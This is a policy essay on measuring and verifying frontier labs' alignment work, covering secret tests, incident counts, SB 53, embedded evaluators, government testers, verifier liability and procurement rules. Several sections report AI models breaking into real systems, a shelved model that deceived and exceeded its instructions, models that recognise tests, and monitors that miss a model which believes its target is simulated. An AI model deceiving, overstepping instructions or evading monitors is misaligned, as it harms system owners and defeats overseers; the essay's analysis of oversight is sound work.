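### How to tell whether alignment work rose or fell

**Staff and computing power** are the most direct measures of effort. A regulator could require labs to report the researcher-months and computing time they spend on each kind of safety work, using definitions it fixes in advance. Without these, a lab can raise its figures by relabelling other work. For example, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed stronger safeguards under three headings: securing research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning, and alignment research. Only alignment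 research is plainly alignment work, though all three are useful.

The regulator should ask for totals as well as shares. A lab that goes from 100 alignment researchers out of 1,000 to 150 out of 2,000 has increased its alignment effort, but the share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. If the risk grows with the lab's capabilities work, the share may matter more. As labs automate their research, staff numbers will become less informative and computing time more so.

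**Results on unseen tests** help to separate real improvement from preparation. The regulator can publish half of its scenarios and keep the other half secret. If a lab's score rises by 30 points on the published half and by 5 on the secret half, most of the gain is specific to the published scenarios. This works only if the secret half doesn't leak, and leaks are hard to prevent. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a state exam. Secrecy also doesn't help if a model can tell that it is being tested, even if it hasn't seen the scenario before, so the regulator should report any signs of this alongside the score.

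**Incidents** are closest to what the public cares about, but the number a lab finds depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It then found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. A lab that had stopped after the first search would have looked safer than one that kept going. Labs should therefore report how many transcripts they searched, and how, alongside every incident count.

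Automatic searches can also miss important cases. A model that convinces itself that its target is simulated leaves a record that looks innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues write that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's earlier incidents.

**Delayed releases** show that a lab gave up something for safety, but they are an ambiguous measure of alignment work. A lab may delay a model because it set itself a stricter standard or because it did the earlier work badly.

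### OpenAI's shelved model

The clearest example of a delay is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reported that the company had planned the model for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and that its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task.

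The decision shows that a lab can act on alignment tests even when no law sets a pass mark. OpenAI's internal bar was therefore above the legal baseline, so a lenient official test would put the company in the same position as the lab at 5 that faces a baseline of 3. Managers under commercial pressure might then point to the official pass and ask why their own researchers want more.

It is less clear why OpenAI held the model back. Its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems. Such public attention may not last. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but objects to a private firm deciding whether a potentially dangerous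 product reaches the public. An official baseline would answer that objection only if it were at least as strict as the standard OpenAI applied.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. In November, the Carnegie Endowment published a study of the law's implementation, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* presents the law as a way to generate evidence. Labs design their own safety practices and disclose what supports them, and public bodies check the claims. The study concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

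The Hugging Face break-in exposed the second of these gaps. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. So anyone who judged the law by the number of reported incidents would have missed one of the most important events of its first year.

Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53 led labs to do more alignment work. The law has influenced other legislatures, and OpenAI asked California in August to expand its safeguards (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Neither fact is strong evidence of what labs do internally. A lab may want a stricter law because it already meets the new standard and its rivals do not.

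### Comparing labs on either side of a threshold

SB 53 seems to offer a natural experiment because its heavier duties start above $500 million in annual revenue. A lab with $510 million should resemble one with $490 million in most respects, so if the larger one does much more alignment work, the law is a likely reason. Economists often use thresholds this way, and the method works well when there are thousands of companies to compare.

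Only a handful of labs develop frontier AI. Suppose researchers could compare four labs above the threshold with four below it, and the share of staff working on alignment typically varied between labs by five percentage points. The law would have to change the average share by nearly nine points before a standard statistical test could distinguish its effect from chance. If labs devote about 10% of their staff to alignment, the law would have to almost double that share or cut it almost to zero.

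Few labs are near the revenue threshold, and the largest are far above it. Smaller labs may adopt the same practices early because they expect to cross it, or may book revenue in ways that keep them below it. The EU's rules have no revenue threshold, so they can cover labs both above and below this one.

A better comparison is between areas of safety work within the same lab. If an official test covers cyberattacks but not deception, researchers can compare how the lab's staff, computing time and secret-test results change in each area after the test begins. If work on cyberattacks grew at the expense of work on deception, that would be direct evidence of the multitask problem. The comparison is still imperfect because a scandal over deception could change the lab's priorities at the same time. It also requires figures from before the law takes effect, so a legislature should make labs report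 them at least a year before the first official test.

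## Choosing who does the testing and who pays them

Secret tests, honest incident counts and a fair review of a lab's safety case all need a competent tester. A legislature can give the job to a government agency, to a licensed private verifier that the lab hires, to an outside evaluator who works inside the lab, or to the lab's own staff under a regulator's supervision. The choice affects alignment work because a lab gains little from doing work its tester can't recognise, or from fixing faults its tester would rather not report.

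| Tester | What it can see | Who can dismiss it | Effect on the lab's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand, plus classified information about threats | Ministers and legislators, but not the lab | The lab can't pick a lenient tester, but it gains if the agency is too short of staff to look closely |
| Licensed verifier paid by the lab | Internal records, as far as the licence and the contract allow | The lab, by hiring a rival; the government, by revoking the licence | Alignment work pays if the verifier fears losing its licence more than losing its client |
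| Evaluator inside the lab | Potentially most of what employees see, including training and unreleased models | The lab, unless a law guarantees the evaluator's place | Neglect is hard to hide from the evaluator, but outside pressure depends on what the evaluator may publish |
| The lab's own staff, under supervision | Everything, though the regulator sees only what it samples | The lab's managers | Weak, unless the regulator checks often and can punish |

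Whether a company can replace its tester matters more than whether it pays the tester. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of the FDA's reviews, but they can't take an application to a rival agency.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

The idea behind licensed verifiers goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield both had positions at OpenAI at the time. In their scheme, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for licences. Every company in the market must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but may switch to another. The government checks the results among each regulator's clients and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

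The main argument for a market for verification is that public agencies can't match the money and talent that go into building AI. A market would give specialists a reason to leave the labs and start companies that compete to invent better and cheaper tests. Hadfield made the case again in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), arguing that funding a government agency to run the tests isn't enough because nobody yet knows how much testing would show that a system is safe.

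Audit methods are immature. A review of audits of complete AI systems, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

The standard objection is that verifiers can also win clients by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield answer that every verifier must meet the government's standard to keep its licence, so verifiers would compete only on cost and efficiency. That works if the government can tell when a verifier falls short. It can count crashes for self-driving cars, but catastrophic AI risks may produce nothing to count until it is too late. Until then, the clients of lenient and strict verifiers look much the same.

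Leniency is a problem in other testing markets. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Firms that test AI labs may have a stronger incentive to be lenient, because a lab is a far more valuable customer than a driver.

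The small number of labs also weakens the case for a market. Clark and Hadfield imagined a government supervising 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. If five verifiers served five labs, the government would supervise as many organisations as before, and a verifier that lost one client might lose its whole business.

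*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) formally models how a government could pay verifiers to be careful. Companies in the model see how good their verifier is before they decide whether to cut corners. In a simple example with the same structure, the government pays a verifier 3 for each lab, and careful testing costs the verifier 1. Labs behave safely under a careful verifier and cut corners under a careless one, which catches nothing.

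| When the government pays | Careful verifier's profit | Careless verifier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 3 |
| Only if the verifier catches an unsafe lab | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the government finds a fault the verifier missed | 2 | 1.5 |

Rewarding verifiers for catching unsafe labs fails because a careful verifier deters those labs and then has nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend the third rule. The figure of 1.5 assumes that the government discovers half of the careless verifier's misses. If it discovered less than a third, carelessness would again be more profitable. A market in verifiers therefore still needs a government that can test AI models itself. Bova and colleagues' model also matches companies with verifiers, so it leaves out the problem of labs shopping for a lenient one.

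### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay a tester comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factory picked the auditor and negotiated the fee, much as an AI lab might hire a verifier.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for two years at 233 factories, chosen at random from 473. The new rules assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

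Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the share was 59% in independent measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly where the factory hadn't hired them.

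Factories that came under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of being closed by the regulator.

Testing more often does not have the same effect by itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists reported another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of official inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator was already aiming its inspections at the worst offenders, and the extra visits mostly found violations too small for it to punish. An honest tester gives a lab a reason to do more alignment work only if a bad report has consequences.

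The 2013 experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the fixed fee or the remeasuring. Remeasuring is also the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can resample a chimney within days and compare the two readings, but two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about a model's alignment.

A regulator could assign each lab a licensed verifier at random for a fixed term, pay the verifier from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. If five labs each paid $20 million a year into the fund, it would collect $100 million a year. For a lab at the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold, $20 million is about 0.6% of its annual AI development budget.

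Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes sectors, and recommend research before anyone settles on a funding model. Charging the businesses that use AI would fit a law that excuses them from testing, because they could pay with part of what they save. If 2,000 banks and hospitals each contributed $50,000 a year, they would raise the same $100 million. Paying would also give them a claim to see detailed results, which could keep them interested in which lab is safer.

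### Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX

Self-certification is cheap and leaves the testing to the people who know the product best. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may certify their own compliance, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023). But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that internal audits lack independence and depend on the company's willingness to carry them out.

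The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its checking. Clark and Hadfield describe how the arrangement loosened. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers whom the manufacturer paid but who reported directly to the FAA. It later began to authorise a whole unit within the company, which chose and managed its own staff. This left the FAA to supervise the unit mainly through spot checks.

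The FAA's spot checks were limited. In 2015, a government watchdog found that one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 people had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. FAA oversight focused on checklists and minor paperwork errors rather than the systems most important to safety. In an earlier investigation, the watchdog found that FAA managers had overruled their own staff, who had recommended removing an administrator of Boeing's unit.

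Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. One aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after MCAS acted on false readings, killing 346 people in total. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

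Some people at Boeing had seen problems, but according to press reports that Clark and Hadfield cite, managers discouraged employees from reporting them. The US House committee that investigated the crashes published a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did checks for the FAA. In it, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

An alignment researcher who certifies a lab's own model could face similar pressure shortly before a release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that labs sometimes heed internal warnings, but a regulator can't count on that. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals in these units and made it unlawful for their supervisors to interfere with their work. An AI law that relies on self-certification should include both protections from the start.

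### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside evaluator can work in a lab's offices without being on its payroll. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement because tests on a finished model come too late to catch harm from models that the lab has been using internally. Such tests also reveal little about the lab's monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo, which specialises in tests for deception, says that testing the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development.

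This arrangement could encourage alignment work that an official test doesn't measure. Unlike an evaluator who sees only the final score, one who watches training can give a lab credit for finding out why a model deceives its users, even if no score improves.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October. The team is from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. METR has six people on site with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions.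 Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Both pilots are fairly narrow in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

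OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) made the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praised the choice of assessors.

A stronger objection is that the lab can end these arrangements whenever it likes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its funding is less of a concern because it relies on donations, although labs give it free access to models.

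Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they can grow too close to the people they oversee. In 2009, a review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to banks. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how a lab works.

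Amodei's November 2026 proposals would write much of this into law. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Giving evaluators a legal right to stay would address Gyges's point about revocation if the law also stopped labs from replacing evaluators they disliked. The waiting period would give evaluators time to find a fault in the model before it could carry over to the next one.

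### What METR has been able to publish about Anthropic

METR's recent reviews give some idea of whether an evaluator that depends on a lab's cooperation will criticise it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers did their work before the new access terms and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

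The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

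A certificate would have recorded only a pass. The published reasons also show Anthropic what it still has to improve, because a verdict based on its models' limited capability will stop holding as they become more capable. After that, only better safeguards or better alignment could justify the same verdict.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

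Deeper access has made METR's findings harder for outsiders to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. A law could also give a regulator access to the unredacted version, so that it could judge whether each redaction was justified.

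These reviews are encouraging, but they came when METR agreed that the overall risk was low. No embedded evaluator has yet had to say publicly that its host's most valuable model is too dangerous to release.

### When the government runs out of time

In the United States, the government tester would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that already tests models with the labs' consent. It is small for the task. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI had substantially less.

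The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year. Khan doubts that money for computing is the main constraint, because testing a model costs far less than training one. CAISI would have to outbid the labs for a few specialists and build classified computing facilities. OpenAI has proposed special powers to hire quickly, but Khan notes that these would not close the pay gap.

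Despite these limits, Khan thinks Congress should consider having the government do the assessments itself. Private assessors are useful when an agency has too many products to handle, but here it would have only five labs to assess. A government team would also avoid the conflict of interest that comes with being paid by the lab. However, the number of assessments could grow as labs release more versions and use more models internally.

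A government tester has to earn the labs' trust too. Hadfield cites a case from June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the model was dangerous, and she writes that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. If an agency keeps its reasons secret, a lab that fails may not learn what to fix.

A law also needs a rule for tests that run late. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the lab could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI has the most work.

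Suppose CAISI has three teams, each test takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If five labs submit models in the same week, the teams finish three tests on day 30 and the other two on day 60. Under OpenAI's rule, the last two labs could release their models on day 45 with their tests half done. A lab that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit its model when the queue was longest. A 15-day extension, the kind of remedy Khan suggests, would let CAISI finish all five.

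If the delay were open-ended, however, a lab with a sound model could lose months of sales because the agency was understaffed. Allowing only one fixed-length extension, and charging fees that let CAISI hire more testers when demand rises, would limit that loss.

Deadlines can also make testers less careful. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA economists disputed some of the data. A legislature could reduce the pressure by letting an agency report that it needs more time without treating the delay as a failure.

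### Protecting verifiers from lawsuits

The Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI's director license the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* notes that the draft would also shield IVOs from liability, as the FRONTIER Act does. An injured person could still sue the lab, but generally could not sue the IVO that had judged the lab's precautions adequate.

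There are good reasons to give verifiers some protection from liability. A verifier might earn $20 million a year from a lab whose model could cause billions of dollars in harm, so few firms would enter the business if one missed fault could ruin them. A lab could also threaten to sue a verifier to get it to soften a critical report.

Full immunity, however, leaves the licence as the main thing a careless verifier can lose. Suppose thorough testing costs a verifier an extra $5 million a year, and skipping it carries a one in ten chance each year of leading to an accident and being discovered. If the verifier would then lose a licence worth $40 million in future profits, its expected loss from skipping is $4 million a year, so it saves money by skipping. If it would also have to pay $30 million in damages, the expected loss rises to $7 million a year, and thorough testing is cheaper.

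Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, provided that the safe harbours leave no gap in liability. A legislature could bar labs from suing over honest findings but let injured people sue a verifier that was grossly negligent or lied. The legislature could also cap the damages and require insurance up to the cap, as the SAFETY Act does for sellers of anti-terrorism products. In the example, a cap of $20 million would still make thorough testing worthwhile, and the verifier would know in advance the most it could lose.

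## Keeping buyers interested in safety once a regulator has tested the model

A lab that has passed an official test gets no further reward from the tester until the next test, however good the tester is. Until then, pressure to improve safety has to come largely from customers. In Tsoy's model, a lab can charge more for a safer AI system because accidents cost its customers money, but only if customers can tell which system is safer. The US government is the easiest buyer to study because it publishes its purchasing rules.

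### Which tests a US agency must run itself

The White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 sets the strictest requirements for "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deploying it and write an impact assessment. If it cannot inspect the underlying model, it can query the service and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. An agency that does not meet the requirements must stop using the AI. Small pilots are exempt. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, but must report the waiver to OMB within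 30 days and recertify it every year.

Under M-25-22, an agency must test the products vendors offer, as far as practicable, and its contract must let it keep testing after the purchase. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data, which should resemble the data in real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must watch closely and ask for enough detail to reproduce the results.

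The two memoranda are in tension, since one lets an agency give its test data to the vendor and the other calls for keeping the data secret. An agency can satisfy both by sending the vendor one set of test cases and querying the service itself with another.

A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, followed in December. It requires agencies to ask vendors of language models for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guidance and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also ask for the vendor's own test results to establish that a model is truthful and politically neutral, which is the purpose of all these requests. Truthfulness overlaps with alignment, but these documents would reveal little about whether a model exceeds its instructions during a long task. Hickok (2026) criticises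 the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the memorandum.

| Check | What the agency must do | What it may take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Security of a cloud service | Authorise its own use | A security assessment made for the whole government |
| Abilities and limits of a product on offer | Test it, as far as practicable | Vendor demonstrations in realistic conditions |
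| High-impact use, before deployment | Test it and assess its impact | Results the vendor obtains on the agency's data |
| Performance after purchase | Monitor it, using its own data for independent evaluations | Vendor tests that the agency watches and can reproduce |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Request documents and judge them | The vendor's documents and test results |

A footnote in M-26-04 may matter most for labs' incentives. It lets agencies use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if the invitation to bid lists the relevant criteria. An agency can therefore score a model higher for exceeding the minimum, but it doesn't have to.

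### What agencies did when the deadline came

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the M-25-21 practices to their high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others.

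Other agencies relabelled some uses as not high-impact, including two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at the Department of Energy and a records system at the Environmental Protection Agency. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that neither replied nor published an update.

In August the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category too (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). The Federation of American Scientists observes that the current rules leave agencies to build more of their own oversight, and that some lack the staff to do so.

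These responses show that a duty to test can change what a buyer does, since Veterans Affairs withdrew systems it had already deployed. They also suggest that many buyers will avoid testing if the law gives them an easy way to do so, and an official pass for the underlying model would make it very easy. The inventories record whether an agency tested, but not how well, and nobody appears to have studied whether any lab changed a model in response.

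### What the government's standard contract adds

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use. Its new clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its output less truthful.

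The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's own agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A vendor therefore can't use its standard terms of service to take back the right to test.

The most useful part for a buyer concerns replacement models. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a successor while the old model is still running. The agency gets at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. It can also test the product as its staff use it.

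The contractor's duties are weaker than they first appear. The contractor has to make only "reasonable efforts", and the seven days start only when it identifies a change, the same weakness as in the RISE Act's 30-day rule. A contractor that only resells a lab's model cannot control when the lab retires it, and its main duty is to pass on the lab's notice within five business days. If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down only up to 25% of the order's value.

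Some of this reflects pressure from industry. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to parts of the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A private company can copy the clause, as Zava recommends, but it will usually have less bargaining power than the federal government.

### Shared security checks, and Canada's alternative

US federal agencies already share security assessments of cloud services through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. An accredited assessor examines each service, usually at the provider's expense. A 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate, though an agency can ask for more if it shows a need. An official at each agency must still authorise that agency's own use of the service.

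FedRAMP is a sensible model for dividing up AI verification. Encryption and access controls work much the same for every agency, so one examination can serve them all. Whether a chatbot gives correct advice about veterans' benefits depends on how it is used, and FedRAMP leaves that question to the agency. However, the scheme does little to reward excellence, because a provider that far exceeds the security requirements gets the same authorisation as one that only meets them.

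Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) ties the amount of checking to how much a system could affect people's rights, health or income. A government department must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and must test for unintended bias before launch. Above the lowest level, it must also consult outside experts and publish at least a summary of their review. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it.

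A regulator's approval of the underlying model would not change the Canadian level, because the level depends on how the decision affects the applicant. The published questionnaire also makes it harder to relabel a risky use quietly than under the American rules. But officials supply the answers themselves. The directive also covers only administrative decisions, so many everyday uses of AI fall outside it.

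### What private buyers ask for

Private buyers rarely publish their requirements, and the best-known surveys come from investors with stakes in AI companies. One of these, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Andreessen Horowitz, 2025), found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy. The CIOs used public benchmark rankings as a first filter and then ran their own tests. Buyers like these would probably use an official result the same way, which is mildly encouraging. But by "security" they mostly mean data protection, which a lab can improve without doing any alignment work.

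Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Most customers' threats to leave are therefore weak. They have more leverage when a new model comes out, because they can refuse it or delay paying for it.

Buyers also ask for certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, sets out how a company should manage AI risks, and Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. An auditor checks that the company has suitable policies and follows them. The certificate doesn't show how often a model deceives its users, and it doesn't help a buyer choose between the several large suppliers that hold one.

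Contracts could give a lab a more direct reason to care about safety, but the indemnities in AI suppliers' standard terms mostly cover copyright claims. Microsoft's indemnity, announced in 2023, applies only if the customer uses the filters Microsoft specifies. For other harm, standard terms typically cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a vendor that pays a lab $300,000 a year and loses a $3 million lawsuit over the model's error could recover at most a tenth of the award from the lab.

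### What insurers exclude and what they test

Insurers have started to put the exclusions that Jergler described into ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. If a deployer's insurer adopts them, the deployer has to pay for the AI's mistakes. This gives the deployer more reason to choose a careful lab, if it can afford the losses and notices the exclusion before an accident.

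A few specialist insurers cover AI systems, and they test the systems first. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and examines each system before setting a price. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It measures a system's initial performance and pays for certain losses if performance later falls well below that level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines insurance with a certificate for AI agents and tests the agents with simulated attacks.

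These tests suit a deployer better than a central test of the model alone because they examine the finished product. But an insurance policy that pays out when performance deteriorates mainly rewards keeping a system as good as it was. To encourage improvement, the insurer must also charge less for a system that starts out safer. There are no public figures on whether such discounts are large enough to influence a lab.

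### How credit ratings replaced investors' own checks

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Lawrence White's *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) describes how US law came to depend on these opinions. In 1936, regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the agencies' manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission started using ratings to set how much capital brokers needed, and decided which agencies' ratings counted. In the same decade, the agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued the bonds.

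US capital rules made a high rating valuable to banks whether or not it was right. From 2002, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities made from such mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

Manuel Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) compared the issue prices of mortgage securities with their later performance. Some buyers had kept checking for themselves, since the securities below triple-A that investors priced as riskier than their rating implied did perform worse. But among triple-A securities, prices did not predict which ones would fail, and buyers had apparently stopped looking for differences between them. An official AI test that reports only a pass would put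 every approved model in a similar top category.

Official recognition may also have made the ratings less reliable. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2018) found that companies Moody's rated after the 1975 rule defaulted more often than companies given the same rating before it. Moody's had begun charging issuers a few years earlier, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

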